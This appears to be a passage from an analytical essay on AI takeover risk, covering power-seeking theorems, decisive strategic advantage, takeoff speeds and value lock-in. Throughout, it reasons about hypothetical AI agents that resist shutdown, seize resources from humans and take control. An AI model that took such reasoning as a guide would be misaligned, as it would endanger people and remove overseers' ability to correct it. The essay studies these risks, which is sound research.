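Bostrom argues that an impatient agent can still have reason to keep expanding, even though the speed of light limits how fast its holdings can grow and discounting makes distant gains shrink exponentially. Discounting shrinks the value of the resources used to get those gains at the same rate. If a probe launched in 100 million years will use up resources worth 1 and bring in resources worth 3, both figures may be minute from today's point of view, but the gain is still three times the value of the resources used.

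This agent gathers resources partly for defense, and that reason applies only if there is some outside danger, however slight. It could gather resources in empty space without dominating anyone, but near Earth it would come into conflict with people. Bostrom observes that humans might be threats to such an agent and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". An agent that calculates pi would stop cooperating with humanity if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

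Benson-Tilsen and Soares model this reasoning mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, and their agent wants some of them to be in particular states. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where they worked, a highly capable agent will nearly always take resources from regions it doesn't care about if the resources are worth more than the effort of extracting them. It will leave humans alone only if it cares about the state of the regions they occupy.

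Suppose a region holds resources worth 5 to the agent, and extracting them uses up 3. The agent takes them unless it values the region's present state at more than 2. It would also leave them alone if the inhabitants could fight well enough that extraction would use up 6. The prediction that an agent will take resources is therefore much stronger when nobody can resist it.

### Turner's theorems on optimal policies

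The regions model makes detailed assumptions about how the world works, whereas Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for results that hold for most goals in a broad class of environments. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that brings the highest possible total reward.

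They define an agent's power in a state *s* as how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount factor γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before, E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

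If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its POWER is 9/10.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. To avoid favoring any, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. The player can die immediately, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and survival is better in the other four.

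Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If one action leads to a copy of everything a second action leads to, and perhaps more, then under certain conditions at least as many rearrangements favor the first action as the second. An agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run will therefore tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave.

Real systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to any way of making decisions that is *retargetable*. A Pac-Man player is retargetable if someone could redirect it from death to survival by changing its settings. A player that always moves toward the ghost, whatever its settings, is not retargetable. If every setting that leads to death has *n* counterparts of its own that lead to survival, then settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least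 *n* to one. Turner concludes in his dissertation that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which the path to more power is usually the worse choice. One path leads to three possible final states, and a more direct path leads to two of the same three. The first path has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3, but with random rewards the first is better only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

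### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that these theorems support the claim that agents would resist shutdown, which doesn't explain why an agent would try to take over. Resistance would explain only why humans might fail to stop an agent that was already trying. Power in Turner's sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it to save the whales or drink green tea.

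Another objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland. If ordinary life has ten states to settle in and Dreamland has ninety, an agent with random rewards will find its favorite state in Dreamland nine times out of ten, so by the logic of the theorems, most agents would go there voluntarily.

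If the theorems' defenders accept this, the danger is easy to remedy. They could reply that an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting states as practically the same, but then we can no longer predict what it will do from the number of states, and that number was the reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown. They might add that most goals concern the outside world, where the differences between states matter more. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about which goals agents have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one.

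Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. That doesn't mean Thorstad is likely to commit one, or was lucky to grow up with better values.

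This objection seems correct. The share of rearrangements that favor power would be a probability only if training were equally likely to produce every arrangement. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that this may be hard. The theorems show what to expect when we know nothing about an agent's goals, but someone who has trained an agent usually knows something about them.

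### Power as a choice of lotteries

After criticisms by Gallow and by Thorstad (in *What power seeking theorems do not show*), the philosopher Christian Tarsney set out to find what is true in the idea that most goals favor power. His *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) drops the assumption that the agent receives rewards at each step. In his model, the agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility. The more lotteries a position makes available, the more power it gives.

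Tarsney then asks what an agent with randomly generated goals would choose. Tarsney assumes that every rearrangement of the agent's utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no range of possible utilities is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. "More lotteries" can mean four things, and the result for an agent choosing between two positions, A and B, depends on which is meant.

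| Relation | A gives more power than B if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | It is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A offers all of B's lotteries and every slight variation on them | It is certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | A passes the inclusion test once B's outcomes trade places | It is at least as likely to choose A |
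| Permuted interiority | A passes the interiority test once B's outcomes trade places | It is more likely to choose A |

As an example of inclusion, suppose position B guarantees one outcome and position A lets the agent choose between that outcome and a second one. Half of all random agents prefer the second outcome and choose A. The other half are indifferent between the positions and toss a coin, so 75 percent choose A overall.

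For interiority, suppose B gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance, and A lets the agent move 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If the agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.6. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains from A and will take some risk to reach it. The agent in this example would accept up to a one-in-six chance of getting its worst outcome.

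Permuted inclusion is weaker, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. An agent can take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of *x*, a 1/3 chance of *y* and a 1/6 chance of *z*. Or it can choose between two other lotteries, whose chances of the same outcomes, in the same order, are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in the first and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the second. Swapping *x* and *y* turns the single lottery into the first of the pair, so the pair gives more power in this sense. But agents that prefer *x* to *y* take the single lottery and agents that prefer *y* to *x* take the pair, and both preferences are equally likely.

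Several familiar instrumental goals fit these definitions. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, so survival adds lotteries to its options and removes none. Free information does the same, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy or computing power may improve the agent's chances of getting whatever it wants, which would satisfy interiority, though Tarsney says this takes quite a bit of idealization. In practice, nearly every choice rules out some option, so inclusion and interiority will rarely hold exactly.

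### Why no complete ranking by power exists

Tarsney proves that no score can both rank every position by power and predict which one a random agent would choose.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. In position A, it can rule out one, leaving the other nine with a 1/9 chance each. In position B, it can raise one outcome's chance to 3/12, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

- An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. In A it rules out the bad outcome and expects 1. In B it expects 11/12, because the bad outcome keeps a 1/12 chance.
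- An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0. In A it expects 1/9, and in B it expects 1/4.

Suppose one way of generating random agents nearly always produces agents that are easy to please, and another nearly always produces agents that are hard to please. Neither favors any particular outcome, so both meet Tarsney's conditions. Agents from the first source nearly always choose A, and agents from the second nearly always choose B. A complete ranking has to put A above B, put B above A or rank them equally, and each of these is wrong for at least one source.

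An agent that needs only to be left alone, like the monument's keeper, is easy to please and wants power to prevent a few bad outcomes. An agent that always wants more, like the calculator of pi, is hard to please and wants power to bring about a few very good outcomes. We cannot determine which kind developers will build by counting options.

### When almost everything is within reach

The disagreement disappears when power is absolute. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better than this, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes their value only slightly.

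Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power and seeking power means giving up a quiet private life. Whether any agent could gain near-absolute power is a separate question, and even one that could may not try if its life without power is already very good or the attempt is too dangerous.

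Tarsney leaves it to later work to calculate how many agents would take such a gamble, but a simple case gives some idea. Suppose an agent's utilities for nine outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. On average, its best outcome is worth 0.9, its worst 0.1, and a lottery with equal chances of all nine 0.5. The agent can accept this lottery or bid for absolute power, which brings its best outcome if the bid succeeds and its worst if it fails. If bids succeed half the time, half of all such agents should bid. If an agent that didn't bid could instead choose the better of two outcomes, worth 0.67 on average, a bid would need about a 71 percent chance of success to be worthwhile on average.

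Tarsney also considers agents that simply dislike seeking power. If some agents disliked it enough, any prediction that all agents will seek power would be false. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it, so agents might still tend to seek power overall.

### Power that nobody else loses

None of these definitions mentions taking power from anyone. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are all so meek that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can get any possible order with certainty, so by Tarsney's definition they all have absolute power over the pizza at once.

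The example depends on the friends' willingness to defer. If they insisted on different toppings, one friend could be sure of getting a particular pizza only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney concludes that power is at least partly rivalrous among agents that want different things and won't give way, but leaves open exactly when disempowering others becomes a convergent instrumental goal. Turner and colleagues likewise write that they do not yet formally understand when, or even whether, their power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Thorstad adds, citing Gallow, that removing humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

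Other agents may also stop deferring. A friend who wants anchovies only tonight can rely on the others' good nature, but one who wants them every week for a thousand years has to worry that the others will change their minds. An agent with a long-term goal may therefore want to remove other agents' ability to refuse, even while they still agree to everything, and its reason for seeking power is then partly defensive.

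### What the resource route requires

If an agent wants control for what it can do with it, the threat premise is unnecessary, because the agent would gain from having more resources even if its goals were completely safe from outsiders. The cost premise is also unnecessary in its original form, since the agent isn't choosing control as a defense.

This argument does need a similar comparison, in which seeking control beats every peaceful way of getting resources. Suppose an agent could secure 40 percent of the resources within reach through trade and an agreed share of space. If its success is proportional to its resources, and a bid for control would win it either everything or nothing, the bid is worth making only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. A generous settlement can therefore restrain such an agent, but it has to offer much more than safety, since a promise only to store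 the agent's weights would hardly change its calculation.

The two motives can also add up. If taking control would give an agent 6 units of value from extra resources and 6 from extra safety, but use up 10, neither motive would be sufficient alone, but both together would be. Showing that each motive is too weak by itself therefore doesn't show that the agent won't take control.

The resource route depends on the same premises about power, scope and duration as the defensive route. The scope premise may be easier to satisfy in the resource route, because an agent that wants all available matter for its own project would, if it succeeded, leave little for anyone else to govern.

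Lock-in still requires goal preservation when an agent seeks power for other reasons. If the agent's goal kept drifting after it took over, it would not settle anything permanently, so it must control internal threats to its goal even if it faces no external ones.

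## Whether one agent could gain dominant power

Tarsney's argument that near-absolute power attracts agents with almost any goal matters only if such power is attainable. The power premise holds that some goal-preserving agent can gain a decisive strategic advantage. Being the most capable agent in the world isn't enough to gain one, because the runner-up may be almost as strong, and everyone else together may be much stronger.

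### Bostrom on the leader's head start

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a superintelligence would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He compares the leader's head start with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours or days, the leader will probably finish before any rival starts. If it lasts decades, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

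Past races over strategic technologies give some idea of how long a head start might be. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States did. A four-year lead would be far longer than a six-month takeoff, but only a tenth as long as a forty-year one.

The leader must then choose to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom argues that human groups hold back partly because most people's desire for resources levels off, so they seldom gamble what they have for a chance at everything. Leaders are also unsure whether an attack would work, and they have to control their own officials and generals. He expects a superintelligence to be less restrained in these ways, since its goal might be open-ended and its copies might all share that goal.

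### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every *T* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> times as capable as its rival. The table shows this ratio for a three-month lead.

| Time for capability to double | Doublings in three months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 1 | 2 times |
| One month | 3 | 8 times |
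| One week | 13 | about 8,000 times |

The calculation assumes that the rival stays three months behind even when progress speeds up. This makes sense if each developer's research accelerates when its own AI reaches a certain level. Suppose the leader's AI is twice as capable as the rival's when it becomes good enough to take over the leader's research, and its capability then doubles every week. The rival's AI reaches the same level three months later, by which time the leader's AI has doubled in capability 13 times.

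But if the leader sells its AI to everyone, both developers speed up on the same day. The leader then stays only 2 times ahead, and the rival needs a week to reach the leader's present level. A lead becomes decisive when the leader's progress speeds up only its own research.

A lead can also be temporary. If capability reaches a ceiling after the 13 doublings, the rival will reach the same ceiling three months after the leader. One month before the rival catches up, the leader would still be about 16 times ahead, but it would have to turn that lead into a lasting advantage within the month.

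Kokotajlo (2019), in a post for the research group AI Impacts, argued that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even in a slower takeoff. Sceptics expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread among many projects that trade with and steal from one another, and with coalitions forming against any frontrunner. Kokotajlo replied that a takeoff might run 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of between four months and three years would cover as much ground as a thirty-year lead did then. In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key argument of the post as flawed. Rivals may also learn to copy 10 to 100 times faster, which would weaken any argument of this kind by making four-month leads as rare as thirty-year leads once were.

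### Turning capability into control

An agent's power may grow much less than its capability. Suppose capability means how much research the agent can do in a day, and its economic and military strength grows with the square root of that amount. An 8,000-fold lead in research then gives it about a 90-fold increase in strength. If it started with a thousandth of the world's strength and nobody else's changed, it would now have 9 percent as much as everyone else combined. If strength instead grew in direct proportion to research, it would have eight times as much as everyone else combined.

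*The free world must prevail*, an essay on AI and national security, predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Research might well produce a weapon that matters more than economic output. But nuclear weapons also help the weaker side, because a country that can still launch a few missiles may deter an opponent with a far larger economy. A would-be ruler might therefore have to disable almost all such missiles at once.

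The leader must also keep rivals from copying or stealing its work. If capability doubled every week, a theft that brought a rival within two weeks of the leader would cut an 8,000-fold advantage to fourfold. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects theft to become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. This is plausible for human spies, but it assumes that the AI systems are loyal and hard to hack.

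Rivals might also unite against a leader. If there are nine rivals, each half as strong as the leader, any three of them can outmatch it together. If the leader is 8,000 times as strong as each rival, all nine together are still far weaker. Between these extremes, a lot depends on whether the rivals notice the danger in time and trust one another enough to act.

Finally, a dominant machine's many copies would have to act together, even though copies can diverge. Suppose a leader has 3 units of strength and all its rivals together have 1. If 40 percent of the leader's forces changed sides, it would have 1.8 units against 2.2. A country or a company faces the same risk, because its soldiers and engineers may refuse to cooperate.

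### Hanson on takeover

Robin Hanson has argued against a sudden takeoff, often called "foom", since a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. He expects AI to improve as most technologies have, through many small innovations by many teams. On this view, no single discovery puts one team far ahead, and every team depends on tools and ideas from the others. Farming and industry each raised the world's growth rate enormously, but neither put a single tribe or firm in charge of everyone else.

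In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill stresses that AI systems could copy themselves and so live forever. Hanson answers in his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that immortality doesn't bring about a takeover. He finds a world of competing immortals easy to imagine, and notes that until recently biologists thought individual bacteria, which compete fiercely, were immortal. He concludes that MacAskill must also be assuming that some power with stable values conquers everyone else. Hanson finds only one scenario in the book that seems remotely able to produce this, Bostrom's sudden takeoff. MacAskill wrote that slower takeoffs, and takeovers by many AI systems, are dangerous too, but Hanson thinks MacAskill didn't try to show how they would lead to the same result.

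Hanson is right that immortality would help an agent keep power but not gain it. His case against sudden takeoff is weaker, because it relies on how earlier technologies developed, and none of those could do the research needed to improve itself. If AI systems can do that research, a developer may depend much less on outside ideas, though it would still have to buy chips and electricity from others.

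### Thorstad on the singularity hypothesis

Bostrom treats how fast a machine improves as the design effort put into it divided by its *recalcitrance*, or how hard it is to improve. Once the machine does most of its own design work, each improvement adds to that effort. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that recalcitrance is likely to rise as well, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Thorstad cites economists who calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

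Suppose the first doubling of an AI's capability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes its research twice as fast.

- If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. Any number of doublings would fit into four years.
- If each requires twice as much, every doubling takes 12 months.
- If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows down.

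Thorstad adds that the slowest step limits the whole process. If AI does nine-tenths of the work on a research project instantly but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the project goes only ten times faster. Physical limits on chips and energy also constrain growth, and performance often rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad therefore considers it an extraordinary claim that growth will accelerate for a long time, and thinks its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it.

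These considerations give strong reasons to doubt that growth could accelerate forever, but dominance doesn't require that. Thirteen quick doublings would be enough for the 8,000-fold lead, even if growth then stopped. Diminishing returns would rule out dominance only if they set in before the leader had pulled far ahead.

### Drexler on specialized services

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether there would be a single leading agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a future of many specialized AI services for tasks such as chip design, translation and software testing. Services could also automate the tasks that make up AI research, and better tools would help build still better ones. Machines could then reach superhuman ability in every field without any of them rewriting itself or having plans for the world. Each service would do a limited job with limited resources,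 and people could use some services to check others. Drexler also argues that a world already well supplied with such services could defend itself against a hostile superintelligent agent.

Drexler's argument shows that rapid progress in AI need not produce an agent with a goal of its own to protect, but someone might still build one. Customers may prefer a system that runs a whole project to a hundred services they have to coordinate themselves. Even without such an agent, a government or company that owned the best services could use them to dominate everyone else, and the goals that got locked in would then be its own.

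### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want reformers to work on making the trials faster, and they treat neither AI nor existing institutions as all-powerful. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for any one agent to get far ahead of the others.

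In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. People control much of that power by deciding which accounts, machines and decisions to hand over to the system.

This argument is strongest against an agent that has to work through institutions. An agent that seized power by force wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval, although it would still need fuel, factories, and people or robots to work in them. Slow change can also help the leader. If a rival is three months behind in the laboratory but the rival's army takes two years to adopt anything new, the leader's head start in a conflict is closer to two years.

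### Outgrowing everyone else

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects one country, or a coalition of allies, to become far more powerful than all the others after AI automates research. He reasons that capability would grow faster than exponentially, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. This argument doesn't depend on one machine pulling far ahead in a few days. He thinks a global hegemon is reasonably likely within decades of AGI, but allows that several powers might instead keep their territory indefinitely if it became much easier to defend than to attack.

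Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) works out the economic version of this idea. When two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same factor. After AGI, however, a country could invest its output in making more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to invest. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. The essay models output as

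*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. Suppose *k* is 0.01, time is in years, and two economies start at 2 and 1. After 40 years they have reached 10 and 1.67, so the larger is 6 times as big. After 49 years they have reached 100 and 1.96, and it is 51 times as big. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can describe only a limited period. The essay also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

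Trade is the first obstacle, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and could not outgrow the other three-quarters if they traded with one another. A country would first need more than half of world output. According to the essay, this is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain from AI would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

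No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would also be painful. But if losing trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader's share of the total would stay the same. An economy that doubled every year, or even every week, would quickly make up the loss.

The essay treats the spread of technology as a much more serious obstacle, because others can copy what the leader has to discover. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, and anyone who can buy access to a model can train another one on its output. An American company might also sell AI services to a German manufacturer, whose workers would follow the AI's instructions to build advanced robots in Germany. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country would have to forbid many profitable sales of this kind. The essay concludes that the country could probably succeed with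 a concerted effort, but leaves open whether it would make one.

Members of a winning bloc might also fear being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might remove this fear, and a single government could stop its own provinces from breaking away.

Space offers another source of growth, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. But if a country with 60 percent of world output could claim only 60 percent of the solar system, expanding into space would leave its share unchanged. Expansion would help the country become dominant only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

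One company might conceivably outgrow the world too, but the essay argues that this is unlikely. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else has. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But the essay estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so nine doublings would take about nine years, almost certainly longer than the monopoly would last. A later note describes faster doubling as more plausible if AI software has already improved enormously by then. The government would also have to let a private firm acquire the industrial base for a great army.

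These arguments partly address Hanson's complaint, because they describe how an actor could become dominant through years of growth. But they apply best to countries and alliances, while the power premise requires a holder that keeps its goals, and an alliance of democracies changes its governments every few years. A small group that seized one country with the help of obedient AI systems fits the premise better, and the essay names such a group as one of the few actors likely to be determined enough to block the spread of technology.

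### Gaps between developers in late 2026

Published comparisons show that rivals can follow the leaders closely. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long models that anyone can download take to match the best publicly available closed models, which run only on their owners' computers. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were behind by between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) when they came out, so the gap shows no clear trend.

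Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and found that open models lag by about 4.4 months. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so by the lead-time formula the leading closed models can handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla gives a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, although such trends rarely hold for that long.

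At the present pace, a lead of three or four months amounts to a factor of less than two, which is far short of dominance. The lag also shows that copying works well today. We can't infer from either finding what would happen if one developer's progress suddenly became ten times faster, or if the leaders stopped selling access and rivals could no longer train on their output.

The measurements also have weaknesses. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all models by a single set of tests, because every test reflects the period when it was designed. Public scores also leave out anything companies have not released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which makes one closed developer's lead over another especially hard to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI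 in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their own models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. Two groups with equally good models can therefore differ greatly in what they can do with them.

### Progress in automating AI research

Whether a small lead could grow into a decisive one depends above all on how much AI speeds up research at the company that owns it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of this so far. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively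 attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against the early slowdown that Thorstad's argument would need.

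Whether a speedup leads to dominance depends on whether rivals speed up too. Suppose a company is three months ahead and works at twice the old pace for a year while its rival doesn't speed up. It finishes the year 15 months ahead, measured at the old pace. If the rival also doubles its pace, the lead is still three months of work at the old pace, which the rival can now do in six weeks. METR studied only one company, so its findings can't settle which of these is happening. There are signs of acceleration elsewhere. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000 during one summer.

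Researchers also disagree about which parts of the work AI can take over. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Patel replies that AI research is unusually checkable, since companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and don't need a deep theory of why it works. This seems right for small improvements to a training method, but it is less clear for judging which large and expensive experiments are worth running. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these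 capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Forecasts of a rapid takeoff

Early in 2026, Patel would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration METR measured keeps compounding, but calls this a naive extrapolation. In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

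Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They differ mainly over how likely what Erdil calls the software-only singularity is. In this scenario, AI systems with a roughly fixed supply of computers and data keep finding better ways to use it, and make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too weak to consider this very likely. The disagreement is close to the one between Bostrom and Thorstad over whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. If software alone is enough for such rapid progress, a company could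 pull ahead inside its own data centers before others noticed. If progress also requires more chips and power plants, rivals and governments will see them being built and have time to respond.

These forecasts all concern how soon very capable AI will arrive, but an agent's chance of dominance also depends on how many others have it by then. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the guest argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. If each company had a third of that computing power when AI took over its research, a fast takeoff could put both far ahead of the rest of the world, with neither able to overpower the other.

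## Whether an agent that keeps its goals must fix everyone else's

Suppose an agent gets far enough ahead to dominate the world, and its final goals never change. According to the scope premise, it thereby fixes the values that govern the whole world. The premise conflates three outcomes: the agent's goals stay the same, the agent achieves them, and the world's values become fixed.

Even an all-powerful agent can keep a goal that it never achieves. A machine that wants to find the largest prime number will search forever, because there isn't one. An agent can also achieve its goal while everyone else's values go on changing, as the monument's keeper would if people left the monument alone. And an agent can fix everyone's values and still fail. For example, a ruler that wants people to admire it freely would fail if it built a population that couldn't do otherwise, because that admiration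 wouldn't be free.

An agent that keeps its goal will end up fixing everyone else's values only if the goal demands a lot from other people or if other people endanger it. Goals vary widely in what they demand.

### A maximizer, a valley and a ban

A machine that could defeat everyone else combined, and whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would use the matter in people and their cities, leaving nobody with the means to live by other values. This is global value lock-in under the uncertainty test, because many values might have prevailed before the takeover and only one can afterward. Ord's test, which asks whether change is almost impossible, gives nearly the same result. The machine could stop at any time, but nobody else could make it stop, and Ord counts a world without humans as one kind of locked-in future. The scope premise is therefore true of this machine, even though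 its goal has nothing to do with what anyone believes.

A different machine, equally strong, has the goal that people leave one valley alone. It puts guards around the valley and ignores everything else. The valley's future is locked in under both tests, since a well-informed observer could forecast it and no outsider could change it, but the world's values are not locked in under either. Ord's definition concerns key aspects of a civilization's future, and the fate of one valley is hardly a key aspect.

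This result depends on the guards staying near the valley. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet but gathers resources from much of the observable universe to defend it. If the valley's keeper did the same, other people might keep their own values but have almost no resources left to act on them. A modest goal can therefore have the same effect as a greedy one if the agent sets no limit on its defenses.

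A machine that enforces a single ban is harder to classify. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes twelve possible futures from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence interferes only as much as necessary to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. There are many robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and some people merge with machines, but technological progress is blocked forever.

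The ban is locked in under both tests. Whether the world's values are locked in too depends on how many of them needed the forbidden technology to prevail. Suppose ten value systems each have a 10 percent chance of prevailing in the long run, and three of them could do so only with the help of a new superintelligence. If the ban leaves the other seven equally likely, each now has a chance of about 14 percent, so the range of outcomes has narrowed modestly. If eight of the ten had needed a new superintelligence, only two would remain, at 50 percent each. That could reasonably be called lock-in, even though the machine had no goal concerning anyone else's values.

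### Goals that tell an agent to follow other people

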